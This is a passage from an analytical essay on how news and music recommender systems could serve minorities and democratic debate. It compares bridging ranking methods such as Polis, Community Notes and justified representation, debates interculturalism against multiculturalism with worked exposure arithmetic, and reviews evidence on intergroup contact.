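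None of the four most popular datasets labels the viewpoints or style of its articles, and only the Danish one includes their full text. MIND has no data on its readers' backgrounds, so it can't show whether a recommender serves minority readers worse. All four datasets cover periods without a major election, and the Danish one does so deliberately, but even the liberal model requires a recommender to inform people at election time. The periods are also too short to show whether readers become more tolerant or better informed.

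Political divisions and minorities differ from country to country, so one better dataset would not be enough. Van Drunen and Vrijenhoek want European governments to support several. Existing EU law does little to help, since it lets researchers study the effects of large platforms but probably not obtain data for building alternatives. More detailed records could also harm the people they are meant to help by revealing what members of marginalised groups read.

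### Judging deliberation across a whole society

Stolwijk, Oschatz and colleagues (2023) raise a more basic objection to these measures in *Refining Deliberative Standards for Online Political Communication*. They criticise the assumption that a society becomes more deliberative as each feed becomes more diverse, civil and rational. These qualities can conflict. Many people dislike facing opposing views, so more diversity may lead some to stop taking part. Demanding well-supported arguments favours established positions over new ones, and a dominant group may decide what counts as rational.

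They propose instead to ask whether the whole system of media, movements, parties and parliament reaches reasoned decisions that involve as many citizens as possible on equal terms. Suppose pupils from the minority schools share their experiences in an angry, one-sided online forum. The forum would score badly on a deliberative measure, but if journalists report the stories and a parliamentary committee investigates them, it has helped the country to deliberate. A platform could help by connecting the pupils with journalists and politicians, while sparing readers who dislike harsh language.

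Defenders of feed-level measures can reply that this relies on other institutions doing their part. If Tom gets all his news from one feed, a committee hearing that never appears there will not inform him. A company could also excuse almost any feed by saying that readers will find the other side elsewhere. Habermas, whose work inspired much of deliberative theory, fears that platforms encourage people to retreat into separate publics, although Stolwijk and colleagues note that research has found little evidence that recommenders cause this. The metrics they suggest include exposure, likes and comments. They consider the familiarity of these metrics an advantage, but ranking by engagement increased hostile content in the Twitter audit.

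The objection is a good reason not to demand balanced debate in every feed, but it does not justify ignoring what feeds contain. The standards for a feed should depend on how much of their news its readers get from it. Helberger allows for this when she suggests that a newspaper could put balanced coverage on its front page and use the recommender for background reading.

### Whether people read what a recommender shows them

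Tom may also scroll past every article about the schools. The conference notes *The Assumptions Built into (Research on) News Recommender Systems* (2023) report that Jannie Møller Hartley and Elisabetta Petrucci reviewed 32 articles on diversity in news recommenders and found a widespread assumption that people will read diverse news if they are shown it. They also object that looking at one website reveals little about everything a person reads, and they question whether news organisations need recommenders at all. Vrijenhoek and colleagues concede that their measures do not show whether people read more diverse news, and note that a reader's tolerance for diversity may vary with the topic and the time of day.

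One reply is that a feed can at least give people the opportunity to read about unfamiliar subjects. Tom is unlikely to look for an article about schools he has never heard of, but a clear headline or an explainer at the right level may persuade him to open it. Experiments such as that of Mattis and colleagues address the separate question of whether reading such articles changes people's attitudes.

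A news service can also calculate representation and alternative voices separately for the articles it shows and the articles people open. If the minority's case makes up half of what Tom sees on the subject but none of what he reads, the editors know that reordering the list has not been enough. But making the scores for opened articles the recommender's target would be risky, because the software could raise them by showing him only the most sensational articles about the minority.

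## The view that recommenders should promote what different groups both value

Tom may read an article about the minority schools and think worse of Marta's community afterwards. Some writers want that effect, and ranking by engagement can help them, as the Twitter audit suggested. One proposed remedy is to rank posts higher when people on both sides of a divide find them worthwhile.

The researchers Aviv Ovadya and Luke Thorburn call this bridging. In their definition, a system is bridging to the extent that its choices about what people see increase understanding and trust across a divide, so that people can argue productively, deliberate or cooperate. Nobody has to give up a position or move towards the centre. Ovadya and Thorburn warn that showing people more from the other side, without regard to how they will react, can make relations worse. A deliberative recommender would give Tom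 the best case for the schools even if he was likely to resent it, whereas a bridging recommender would look for an article on the subject that he and Marta would both respect.

Much of the case for bridging is about its effect on the people who write posts. A policy brief from Harvard's Ash Center argues that engagement ranking rewards divisive behaviour with attention, and so helps determine which politicians, journalists and entertainers succeed. If a post reached a wide audience only when different communities liked it, its author would have a reason to consider how people outside their own community would read it.

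### Approval across groups

Nobody can measure trust after every post, so most bridging systems rely on a substitute, which is approval from people who usually disagree.

Polis, an open-source tool for public consultations, helped to shape Taiwan's policy on ridesharing. Participants submit short comments and vote on one another's. Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026), in *The Structure of Bridging*, explain what happens next. The software fills in missing votes with each comment's average, places participants on a two-dimensional map so that people who vote alike are close together, and divides them into two to five groups. It then ranks the comments by group-aware consensus, the product of the approval rates in the different groups:

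$$\text{GAC}(x) = \prod_{g} a_g(x)$$

Here $a_g(x)$ is the share of group $g$ that approves comment $x$. Commonality also multiplies, but across individual users. In Polis, a comment's score changes little if one person dislikes it but is low if a whole group does.

Remesh, a similar platform that the United Nations has used for peacebuilding in Libya, usually uses groups that the organisers name in advance, such as Israelis and Palestinians. It scores each comment by its approval rate in the group that approves of it least.

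Community Notes, on X, works without groups. Volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate how helpful the notes are. The method in *Birdwatch* (2022), named after the feature's original title, is a form of matrix factorisation, the technique that lost the minority's song in the earlier music example. It predicts the rating that person $u$ will give note $n$ as

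$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

The first two terms are the average rating and how generous this rater is. The numbers $f_u$ and $f_n$ place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints, which in practice is largely political. If both are on the same side, their product is positive and the model predicts a good rating. The remaining term, $i_n$, is the note's appeal after allowing for viewpoint, and X publishes notes for which it is high. If only one side likes a note, shared viewpoint accounts for the good ratings in the model, and the note stays hidden.

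*Birdwatch* reports a survey in which people of different political affiliations found the selected notes more helpful than those chosen by a method without bridging. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since tried the feature, according to *Peace in the digital age*, from the Catalan peace institute ICIP. Facebook had also tested the principle on comments. According to internal documents described by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, comments that diverse audiences liked were of higher quality, and users were much less likely to report them for bullying, hate or inciting violence.

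These results concern the quality of notes and comments. In a field experiment on Facebook, Reddit and X, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge tested whether bridging also improves how people feel about one another.

### Three posts about the schools

Suppose 1,000 people use a service, 900 from the majority and 100 from the minority, and the service is ranking three posts about the schools for their feeds. Post A is a film about a football team with players from both majority and minority schools. Post B is a complaint about what the minority schools cost. Post C is an appeal for help to save the minority schools.

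| | Majority approval | Minority approval | Plain approval | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Post B | 95% | 20% | 87.5% | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Post C | 10% | 95% | 18.5% | 0.095 | 0.10 |

Plain approval is the share of all 1,000 people who like a post. For B this is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.20, or 0.875, and for C it is 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.95, or 0.185. Ranking by plain approval gives the order B, A, C. Ranking by either the product or the minimum gives A, B, C.

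Bridging therefore helps the minority somewhat, since a film that most of them enjoy takes first place from a complaint that most of them dislike. The product ignores the size of the groups, so at equal approval rates one more minority supporter raises a post's score as much as nine more majority supporters. But post C, which matters most to the minority, comes last with or without bridging. To overtake A, it would need the approval of about 38 per cent of the majority. In effect, bridging gives each group a veto over the other's favourites. That protects a small group from attack but does not help it raise a subject that the majority would prefer to ignore.

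The same would happen on a music service. Songs that both groups already enjoy would rise in the rankings, and a singer from the minority would have an incentive to write for the majority's tastes. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (Revel, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical platform for fans of two rival basketball teams, the Celtics and the Knicks, where the only posts that appeal to both sides are about a man who once played for both. Ranking by bridging could fill the feed with posts about him and push down what each set of fans came to discuss.

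### Which divides a post has to cross

The table assumes that the software has correctly identified who belongs to the minority. Polis infers its groups from votes and forms at most five, so it may merge a minority that makes up a tenth of the population into a larger group. Blair and colleagues think the basic mistake is relying on a single division of the participants into groups.

To score comment $x$, their alternative takes another comment $y$, separates the people who approve $y$ from those who do not, and checks how well $x$ does in both groups. It repeats this for all the comments and averages the results. Blair and colleagues prove that any measure must have this form if it treats all voters alike, gives the same score if every voter is duplicated, and combines the scores from two sets of comments in proportion to the number of comments in each.

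A single division into two groups can still be scored in different ways, such as by the lower of the groups' approval rates or by the product of the two rates. Suppose 60 people out of 100 approve a comment, and the groups have 70 and 30 members. The lower rate is highest when 42 people from the larger group and 18 from the smaller one approve, which is 60 per cent of each. The product is highest when 30 people from each group approve, which is 43 per cent of the larger group and all of the smaller one. The product is then 0.43, compared with 0.36 when both rates are 60 per cent. Blair and colleagues call the first principle proportionality and the second connectivity, because the second maximises the number of pairs of supporters who come from different groups.

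They propose a measure for each principle. The one for connectivity, pairwise disagreement, is

$$B(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{y} 4\,w_y(1-w_y)\; a_{x|y}\; a_{x|\bar{y}}$$

where $m$ is the number of comments, $w_y$ is the share of people who approve $y$, and the last two terms are the approval rates of $x$ among those who approve $y$ and those who do not. Suppose that two of six people approve $y$, and that $x$ has the support of one of these two and three of the other four. This division contributes 4 × 1/3 × 2/3 × 1/2 × 3/4, or 1/3, to the average. The measure also has a simple interpretation. Take every pair of people who approve $x$, find the share of comments on which they vote differently, and add up these shares. The total is proportional to $B(x)$, so a comment scores well if many people approve it who disagree about much else.

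For proportionality they use a kind of average, the $p$-mean, which for two groups with approval rates $a_1$ and $a_2$ is

$$M_p = \left(w\,a_1^{\,p} + (1-w)\,a_2^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

If $p$ is 1, the score is plain approval. As $p$ falls, the lower rate counts for more, until it alone determines the score. When the division is between the majority and the minority, post C scores below post B at every value of $p$, because C's score is never above 0.185 and B's is never below 0.20.

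Blair and colleagues tested the measures on approval votes from French presidential elections. In the 2007 data, both of their measures ranked François Bayrou, a centrist, first. Forty-seven per cent of voters approved of him, and these supporters disagreed about many other candidates. The Polis method ranked him eleventh out of twelve because of how it had grouped the voters. It ranked Arlette Laguiller first, though her supporters were fewer and more alike.

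Missing votes make the Polis method even less reliable. Half of the public Polis datasets contain less than about 16 per cent of the possible votes. When the researchers hid votes from the French data in a way that imitated Polis, the method's ranking with few votes tended to be the reverse of its ranking with complete data. The new measures' rankings remained stable.

The choice of measure can also change what counts as common ground. In a Polis discussion of Seattle's 15-dollar minimum wage, the top comment under the Polis method was a worry that customers would spend less as prices rose. Under the minimum-based measure, averaged over many divisions, it was a statement that no business should pay less than a livable wage. Under pairwise disagreement, it was a milder comment that something had to be done about inequality and that the 15-dollar wage was an imperfect start.

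Averaging over many divisions can disadvantage small minorities. The factor $4w_y(1-w_y)$ is 1 when a comment splits people evenly but only 0.36 when it separates a tenth from the rest. If few comments also concern the minority, the division that matters most to its members will hardly affect the average. Blair and colleagues expect contentious issues to attract more comments, which is plausible for a dispute between two large camps but less so for one that most participants never think about. They also suggest giving more weight to comments with clear and relevant ideas, and a service could use such weights to make up for a minority's small numbers.

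### What happens to controversial subjects

Ranking by shared approval can also make whole subjects less visible. In *Bridging in Social Media Feeds Censors Controversial Topics*, Milli, Thorburn and colleagues studied 70 million web addresses shared on Facebook. A simple form of bridging could raise the quality of the websites among the top-ranked links, but it could also lower the rank of links about controversial topics. Thorburn, who helped to define bridging, is one of its advocates.

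People on both sides of the school dispute may love the same soup recipe, but no article about the schools is likely to be as popular with both. Community Notes shows a similar pattern. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) reports that X published 27 per cent of the notes about scams and fraud, but only 9 per cent of those about climate and 6 per cent of those about Israel and Gaza. This may be partly because it is easier to show that an advertisement is fraudulent than to settle a dispute about a war.

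Milli, Thorburn and colleagues suggest taking topics into account when ranking. A service could compare posts about the schools only with one another and reserve some places for them. This would stop the recipe from displacing them, but it would not help post C, because A and B are also about the schools. Somebody would also have to decide what the topics are and how much space each deserves.

Clyde (2022), in *Algorithmic Systems Designed to Reduce Polarization Could Hurt Democracy, Not Help It*, objects to the whole approach. He fears that an algorithm that rewards bridging will soften public debate and silence some views, and asks whether climate campaigners should have to tone down alarming news to be heard. He argues that extreme positions sometimes move a society forward. He also does not think a ranking can reproduce what happens in a citizens' assembly, where people spend days with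 moderators and experts and leave with opinions they can endorse on reflection. Someone scrolling through a feed sees only posts that an algorithm predicts will please both sides.

Supporters can answer that bridging, properly defined, leaves disagreement in place, and that platforms that rank by engagement also favour some kinds of speech, with less thought for the consequences. Both points are fair, but the first defends only the goal of bridging, not the metric. A system that ranks by approval across groups cannot distinguish a post that people dislike because it insults them from one they dislike because it tells them something unwelcome. The pupil's furious account of her teacher would probably rank low, and so might posts from campaigns for minority rights, which have often started with little support from the majority.

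Two groups can also agree at the expense of a third. Suppose a country has two large political camps and a small ethnic minority, and a post mocking the minority appeals to 80 per cent of each camp and 5 per cent of the minority. If the software counts only the two camps, the product of these shares is 0.64, a high score. If it counts the minority as a third group, the product falls to 0.03. Bridging between left and right, the usual form in the United States, therefore does not protect cultural minorities unless the software also treats them as groups.

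### Guaranteeing everyone something

Revel and colleagues keep the bridging score but limit what a service may do to maximise it. Their limit is justified representation, a rule from the theory of elections. Suppose a service with $n$ users has $k$ places to fill. If at least $n/k$ of the users all approve some particular comment, the list must contain something that at least one of them approves. Formally, if $A_u$ is the set of comments that user $u$ approves, a list $S$ satisfies the rule when

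$$|G| \ge \frac{n}{k} \;\text{ and }\; \bigcap_{u \in G} A_u \neq \emptyset \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; \exists\, u \in G:\; A_u \cap S \neq \emptyset$$

for every group of users $G$. The groups come from the approvals, so the service does not need to know anyone's ethnicity or politics, and different groups can qualify on different subjects.

For example, suppose 60 people like the same ten posts and another 40 like ten different ones. A list of the ten most popular posts would include nothing the 40 like. With 100 people and ten places on the list, the threshold is ten people, so the rule requires the service to include something the 40 like. One post would be enough, although a proportional share would be four. Revel and colleagues leave stronger versions of the rule to later work.

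They tested the rule on comments from two Remesh sessions about American campus protests, each with about 300 participants. For each of ten questions, they chose eight comments twice, once by score alone and once with the rule. To apply the rule, an algorithm added comments until the list met it, then filled the remaining places by score. They used three scores: the number of approvals, which they treat as engagement; the lowest approval rate among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning participants; and a rating from Google software that assesses a comment's text for qualities such as compassion and reasoning.

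| Score | Participants with no comment they approve | With the guarantee | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 18% | 5% | 1.05 |
| Lowest approval in any political group | 15% | 4% | 1.06 |
| Text qualities | 4% | 2% | 1.18 |

Bridging alone left almost as many people with nothing as engagement did. The guarantee greatly reduced their number and lowered the bridging score only a little. The drop is expressed as the total score of the best list without the guarantee divided by the score of the list with it, so 1.06 means a drop of about 6 per cent.

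In theory the guarantee could reduce the bridging score much more, by up to nine-tenths for a list of ten comments. But if people fall into a few groups, each of which agrees on at least one comment, a service can satisfy the rule with one comment per group. With three groups and eight places, the best bridging score without the rule is then at most 1.6 times the best score with it. In the test, satisfying the rule never took more than two comments.

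Revel and colleagues point out that the test has limits. Participants voted on only a small share of the comments, and Remesh's software predicted whether they would approve of the rest. Nobody has yet tried the guarantee on a live platform, where a service would have to infer approval from likes and similar signals. The political groups were also much larger than many cultural minorities.

The rule's effect depends heavily on a group's size. If the service in the school example has ten places, a group needs 100 members to qualify. Post C has 185 supporters, 90 from the majority and 95 from the minority. Suppose posts A and B are already on the list, and that within each group liking one post is unrelated to liking another. Then only about 32 of C's supporters like neither A nor B, far too few for the rule to require another post. Even if nobody in the minority liked anything else on the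 list, the 95 who like C would be too few on their own, though they would qualify if the list had eleven places. The rule prevents a service from leaving large groups with nothing, but it counts a minority member who enjoyed the football film as represented, whether or not anyone else hears about the campaign to save the schools.

### Labelling what each community shares and disputes

*Prosocial Media* (Weyl, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) would reserve a place for divisive posts. It draws on a 1947 American commission on press freedom, chaired by Robert Hutchins, which held that the press should present a society's common facts and values as well as a representative picture of the groups within it. The paper calls content of the first kind "bridging" and content of the second kind, which fairly represents one side of a dispute, "balancing".

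A platform would identify communities from declared memberships or patterns of shared attitudes, and most people would belong to several. Each post would carry a label, which Weyl and colleagues call its social provenance. The label would name one of the reader's communities and show whether its members broadly accept the post or are divided over it, for example "Americans agree on" or "Americans are debating". A "debating" label would link to a summary of the arguments and to leading posts from the other sides.

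The ranking follows the same idea. The score of post $m$ in community $c$ is

$$\psi(m,c) = \iota(m,c) \times \max\{\beta(m,c),\ \delta(m,c)\}$$

where $\iota$ is how much the post interests the community, $\beta$ is how well it bridges the community's internal divisions, and $\delta$ is how typical it is of one side of them. To build someone's feed, the software adds up a post's scores in all her communities. A community counts for more if she is more devoted to it, or if it has a higher weight on the platform.

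Because the formula uses the larger of $\beta$ and $\delta$, post C could score well. It has nearly universal support within the minority, so Marta would see it with a label saying that her community agrees. In the country as a whole, it has no bridging value but is highly typical of one side, so Tom could see it too, with a label saying that the country is debating the schools and a link to the case for closing them. Neither group-aware consensus nor justified representation would give a reason to show it to him.

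Weyl and colleagues also hope that labels on cultural platforms such as TikTok will help people form collective memories, as concerts and sporting events do. They suggest starting by showing users which communities the software has assigned them to and which videos are popular in those communities. A listener would then know that other people were hearing the same song, the awareness missing from Born and Diaz's metric. Farah would at least discover that the service had classed her with religious conservatives, and could reduce that community's weight or leave it.

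The design has weaknesses for small minorities. The software looks for between two and seven main subgroups in each community. A group that makes up a tenth of the population may not be among them, and post C would then not count as representing any side at the national level. A community's weight also depends partly on what it pays or on the advertising it accepts. Weyl and colleagues want platforms to support communities that cannot yet afford this, expecting them to become paying customers later. A poor community with an old language may never become one, so a public body would probably have to pay on its behalf.

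They describe the whole system as speculative and untested, and warn that stronger communities are not always good for democracy. They cite research on interwar Germany, where the Nazi party tended to consolidate power faster in regions with more social capital.

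## Whether shared experience and distinct identities compete

Weyl and colleagues worry that strong communities can harm a democracy, as critics of public support for minority cultures have for decades. This worry has a practical form in a feed, which has room for only a few songs. If a service uses one place for a song from another group, or for one it plays to the whole country, the listener loses a song from her own culture. People who want recommenders to create shared experience may therefore be competing for the same places as people who want them to support distinct identities.

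### Interculturalists and multiculturalists

Ted Cantle led the British government's inquiry into riots in several northern English towns in 2001. He concluded that many people there lived "parallel lives", with no contact between communities. The Baring Foundation (2008) notes that his report called for greater knowledge of other cultures, contact between them and respect for them. A recommender can supply some of the knowledge, but listening to music from another community is not the same as having contact with its members.

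Cantle later blamed multicultural policy for part of the separation. He debated the sociologist Tariq Modood in 2015, and Antonsich's *Interculturalism versus multiculturalism* prints both sides. Cantle argued that public bodies had put people into fixed categories, treated older men as spokesmen for whole communities and funded separate services. He gave the example of a Pakistani teenager from Glasgow, of Muslim descent, who went to a Catholic school and supported Rangers football club. He said officials would classify her as "Muslim". In *Multiculturalism and Interculturalism* (2016), he adds that multiculturalists expect people to consolidate their identity among others of the same background. A feed filled with music from people's own group would help them do this.

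In *What is Interculturalism?*, Gérard Bouchard, who co-chaired Quebec's commission on cultural accommodation with Charles Taylor, defends a different interculturalism. French speakers are the majority in Quebec but less than 2 per cent of the population of North America, so he wants to protect the majority's culture as well as those of minorities. He also wants the groups to interact until a common culture forms from these cultures and mixtures of them. The majority may take precedence in some matters, such as when history lessons give the most prominence to the French-speaking past, but no charter may formally rank it above minorities. By analogy, a Quebec music service could open with a French-language playlist, but it could not lower the ranking of every song by an immigrant.

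Modood answers that equal citizenship includes a right to recognition and support for one's differences, in public as well as at home. He grants that interculturalists have better explained the value of everyday contact and the complexity of people's identities. But some people cannot treat an identity lightly, because others keep calling them backward, alien or terrorists. He calls demanding it of them "a kind of postmodern assimilationism". The teenager from Glasgow might enjoy a feed that mixes all her interests, while her cousin might want mainly Muslim devotional music. On Modood's view, the service should not treat the cousin's choice as a fault to correct.

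Multiculturalists also deny that they favour separation. Meer and Modood (2016), in *Multiculturalism, Interculturalism and Citizenship*, point out that dialogue is central to the work of Taylor and of Bhikhu Parekh, another leading multiculturalist. Meer and Modood think strong minority identities need a strong national identity alongside them, one that minorities have helped to shape.

### Whether secure identities make exchange easier

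Multiculturalists' main reply to the charge that they divide society is that people who feel secure in their own culture are more willing to explore others. In *What is multiculturalism?*, Parekh argues that each culture develops only some human capacities, so its members can learn from other cultures, but that members of a closed culture feel threatened by outsiders and may avoid all contact with them. If he is right, a listener who can easily find music from her own culture may be more open to music from her neighbours' cultures.

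There is some evidence that feeling secure improves relations between groups. GlobalDev describes a project that tested this idea in 17 societies, along with the seemingly rival idea that contact between groups improves relations. *How shall we all live together?*, a meta-analysis of the results, found general support for both. Such findings are mostly correlational, so good relations may instead make people feel secure. The Leiden Psychology Blog's *Why multiculturalism may be good for your health* reports experimental evidence. People had the most positive stress responses to members of another group when both sides had first studied the advantages of a dual identity, such as being both Dutch and a member of an ethnic minority. When both had studied the advantages of a single shared identity, they responded as if threatened. None of this research tested recommender feeds.

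Support for a minority can also keep its members in shared institutions. Bouchard defends allowing the hijab in class partly because it encourages Muslim pupils to stay in public schools. Similarly, a music service can only introduce people to something new while they still use it, and in the simulations by Shashidhar and colleagues, badly served users gradually left.

Yet these arguments do not justify giving a listener only her own group's music. Security may make her willing to hear other music, but the service still has to offer it. Parekh himself would respect groups that prefer to keep to themselves, as long as they meet certain basic conditions. He thinks a diverse society holds together through commitment to a political community and does not need a shared culture. Someone who accepts this has less reason to want common songs but may still want common news.

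Cantle once came close to that position. In Eurozine's *Parallel lives*, written in 2006, he accepted that minorities need to live near one another to some extent, if only to support their shops and places of worship. He wanted more integration in politics and the economy but expected some separation in culture, so that diversity could flourish. By 2015 he was listing cultural life among the areas where segregation causes harm. Separate playlists are therefore harder to defend under his later position than under his earlier one.

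### Who gives up what in a feed of 20 places

A hypothetical music service has 90 majority listeners and 10 minority listeners. Each listener's feed has 20 places, for a total of 2,000. For simplicity, every song belongs to one group and every place gets equal attention.

If everyone hears only their own group's music, minority musicians get the 200 places in the minority listeners' feeds, or 10 per cent of all exposure. Now suppose that everyone gets two songs from the other group. Minority musicians then get 18 places in each of 10 feeds and two in each of 90:

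$$\frac{10 \times 18 + 90 \times 2}{2000} = \frac{360}{2000} = 18\%$$

The table compares this rule with two others.

| Rule | Majority listener's feed | Minority listener's feed | Minority musicians' share of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own group only | 20 own | 20 own | 10% |
| Everyone gets two songs from the other group | 18 own, 2 other | 18 own, 2 other | 18% |
| Only majority listeners get two songs from the other group | 18 own, 2 other | 20 own | 19% |
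| Everyone gets the same mix, in proportion to population | 18 own, 2 other | 2 own, 18 other | 10% |

When every listener gets two songs from the other group, those songs take up a tenth of each feed. Minority musicians lose 20 places in minority listeners' feeds and gain 180 in majority listeners' feeds, so their exposure rises by 80 per cent. Majority musicians lose about 9 per cent of theirs. The percentage change is much larger for minority musicians because they start with so few places and the majority has so many feeds.

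However, half of the minority musicians' audience now comes from the majority, which gives a minority singer a reason to write for outsiders, as bridging does. This may broaden her art or dilute it, and we can't tell which from the exposure share.

The proportional mix is the harshest on the minority, although it looks fair because each group gets places according to its numbers. A majority listener gives up two places and a minority listener gives up 18, while minority musicians get no more exposure than they had when the groups listened separately. A service that wants to create common experience should therefore be wary of giving everyone the same proportional list.

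### Why the same rule weighs more on a minority

Giving everyone two songs from the other group treats all listeners alike within the feed, but they also hear music elsewhere. Suppose that for every 20 songs in her feed, each listener hears another 80 on the radio, on television, in shops and at school. If 72 of these come from the majority and 8 from the minority, the totals are as follows.

| Listener | Own-group songs before the rule | Own-group songs after | Other group's songs before | Other group's songs after |
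|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 92 | 90 | 8 | 10 |
| Minority | 28 | 26 | 72 | 74 |

The majority listener hears 2 per cent less of her own group's music and 25 per cent more of the minority's. The minority listener hears 7 per cent less of her own group's music, a proportional loss more than three times as large, and only 3 per cent more of the majority's. She did not need an introduction to the majority's music because she could already hardly avoid it.

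Political theorists describe the same imbalance in other institutions. Meer and Modood argue that when a state prescribes unity, the minority usually has to do most of the adapting. Parekh, in *Political theory and the multicultural society*, warns that a supposedly neutral state can entrench one community's dominance. Bouchard himself expects the majority's culture to have influence in proportion to its size and social weight, which gives it an advantage even without a recommender's help. According to *L'éclipse de l'interculturalisme au Québec*, disputes over the majority's alleged privilege have helped weaken interculturalism in Quebec.

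A service could respond by asking only majority listeners to make room for minority music. Majority musicians' share would then fall only slightly, from 82 per cent under the equal rule to 81 per cent. Minority listeners could still choose majority songs, and many surely would.

The case for this exemption depends on what people hear elsewhere. If Cantle is right about parallel lives, some minority listeners may get most of their music from community radio, satellite channels and local shops. Suppose a listener hears 80 of every 100 songs outside her feed, and 60 of those 80 come from her own group. If the 20 songs in her feed also came from her own group, she would hear only 20 majority songs in 100, and two more majority songs might be useful to her.

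Basing an exemption on population size can also protect the wrong group. English speakers are a minority in Quebec, but English-language music is widespread across North America. French speakers are the majority in Quebec but a tiny minority on the continent. An exemption based on Quebec's population would protect English speakers, whose language is in less danger. A better rule would depend on how much of each culture people already encounter, including outside the service.

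### When the two aims can share a feed

The aims do not conflict in every list. Suppose a service wants each feed of $n$ places to contain at least $s$ items from the listener's own culture and at least $c$ items that serve shared experience. If $b$ items can count towards both, the aims collide only when

$$s + c - b > n$$

A service with 20 places to fill can include 16 songs from a listener's own group and two shared songs. To include six shared songs and still keep the 16, it needs two songs that count as both.

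If the service plays the same two minority songs to everybody, a minority listener hears her own music, a majority listener is introduced to it, and they can talk about it together. The minority listener still has 20 places for her own culture. Modood sees something similar in the opening ceremony of the 2012 London Olympics, which presented a multicultural idea of Britain to the whole country.

But those two songs would take 200 places, two in each of 100 feeds. All the other minority songs would share the remaining 180 places in the minority listeners' feeds, fewer than the 200 that minority musicians had when the groups listened separately. Two musicians would gain exposure, while everyone else would lose a tenth of theirs. Changing the songs every week would spread the benefit across 104 songs a year. Editors would also have to check that minority listeners valued the chosen songs, since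 music that pleases the majority may not be what the minority wants to preserve.

A service can also pursue each aim in a different part of its interface. It might show everyone the same few works on the opening screen and leave personal playlists unchanged. Cantle's distinction from 2006 suggests another division, with more shared material in news and more freedom in music. Multiculturalists would object if the service filled the opening screen with majority culture and left minority culture to the personal playlists. Modood rejects this arrangement, in which a society tolerates differences as long as people keep them out of public space.

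Setting goals over months gives more room still. Instead of reserving two places in each of ten lists, a service could use all 20 for one evening of music from a single tradition and leave the other nine lists untouched. The listener gives up the same number of places but has time to get used to the music, which two isolated tracks may not allow. If other people hear the programme that evening, they also share the occasion. Longer periods also help when there are several minorities. Two places cannot hold songs from five groups, but over ten lists each group could have four.

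A company might meet its annual target with one festival and ignore minority music for the rest of the year. A monthly minimum would prevent that.

### What data would show how often they collide

How often the aims conflict in a real catalogue depends mostly on $b$, the number of items that serve both. To estimate $b$, the service needs to label items by language and tradition as well as country, and allow each item several labels. Otherwise, a song by a Breton singer and a Senegalese rapper will count for only one group. The service also needs to know which songs minority listeners return to without promotion, and which of those songs majority listeners finish when they hear them. If many songs pass both tests, the service can often satisfy both aims with the same places in its recommendations. If few do, it should check whether the early stages of its recommender discarded suitable songs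 before it concludes that the catalogue lacks them.

Records of what people played do not show what they gave up, so the service would have to log the song that each shared song displaced. For a listener, losing a tenth song by a singer she plays daily matters less than losing the only song in her language. The logs should cover every part of the interface over several months, and surveys or listening diaries could show what people hear elsewhere.

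An experiment could then test whether places in a feed are as scarce as the arithmetic implies. The service would randomly give consenting listeners zero, two or four shared songs per list and measure how much of their own group's music they played in total, including music they searched for. If minority listeners with four shared songs made up the difference through search, the shared songs would have required some effort from them but displaced little of their own music. If they played four fewer of their own group's songs in every 20, the conflict would be as large as calculated.

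## Whether exposure to other groups' content changes attitudes

Many supporters of intercultural exposure hope that people who hear another group's songs, or read its side of an argument, will come to like and trust that group more. Nussbaum's case for art from many traditions and the case for bridging both depend partly on this hope. Researchers have rarely tested it on a recommender, so much of the evidence comes from related subjects.

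### From meeting people to hearing their songs

In 1954 the psychologist Gordon Allport proposed what is now called the contact hypothesis. He argued that members of two groups become less prejudiced when they meet as equals and work together towards common goals, especially if laws, customs or institutions support the contact. He added, in a passage quoted in *Intergroup contact*, that the contact should make them aware of their "common interests and common humanity".

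Pettigrew and Tropp combined 515 studies in *A meta-analytic test of intergroup contact theory* (2006) and found that contact between groups typically reduces prejudice, including ethnic prejudice. Their average effect, 0.4 standard deviations according to the podcast *Can contact between groups reduce prejudice?*, became the benchmark for the field. But few of those studies had assigned people to contact at random. Researchers later found only 27 studies that had done so and had also measured attitudes after a delay, and the effects on ethnic and racial prejudice were substantially weaker. Lowe (2025), in *Has intergroup contact delivered*, notes signs that researchers chose analyses that made their results look significant (p-hacking) and that less welcome results went unpublished. Clochard (2022), in *Contact Interventions*, reviewed 37 experimental papers and concluded that the setting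 of an experiment seems to matter more than the kind of contact.

Users of a recommender encounter another group's content without meeting its members, so only a weaker form of the contact hypothesis could apply. People may think better of a group after learning that a friend has friends in it (extended contact) or after watching members of both groups get along (vicarious contact). Films, posts and songs could work in a similar way. *Can we really reduce ethnic prejudice outside the lab*, a meta-analysis of real-world programmes, found that extended and virtual contact also improved ethnic attitudes, and that changes persisted for at least a month. But taking part in an organised programme requires much more of people than hearing one song in a playlist. *Getting connected* studied two Facebook pages where Israelis and Iranians addressed one another, which is closer to ordinary use. Followers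 who had more contact through the pages were less prejudiced, although people who already liked the other side may have been more likely to join.

Hearing a song in a playlist meets few of Allport's conditions. The listener and the singer have no common task, and the singer does not know the listener exists. Pettigrew and Tropp found that the conditions help but are not essential. A national service that features a minority singer prominently may at least signal equal status and official approval. Still, the listener can love the song without thinking any better of the singer's group. White Americans, for example, danced to black musicians' jazz for decades under racial segregation.

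In an experiment in Flanders, *Diverse news diverse perceptions* found that people who read an article with several viewpoints mainly considered the ones they already held. Exposure can also make relations between groups worse. An unpleasant encounter makes people more aware of who belongs to which group, and the Twitter audit found that angry partisan tweets left readers feeling worse about their opponents. If Tom's first article about the minority schools insults people like him, he may judge Marta by its author.

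### Songs and feelings about other peoples

*Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners* (Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo, 2022) summarises several earlier experiments suggesting that music can affect attitudes to people. Greitemeyer and colleagues found that songs with pro-integration lyrics could reduce prejudice and discrimination against immigrants, whether or not listeners liked the music. Vuoskoski and colleagues played people Indian or West African music and then measured their implicit attitudes, which researchers infer from how quickly someone sorts words and pictures. Listeners, particularly the more empathetic ones, reacted more favourably to faces from the culture whose music they had heard.

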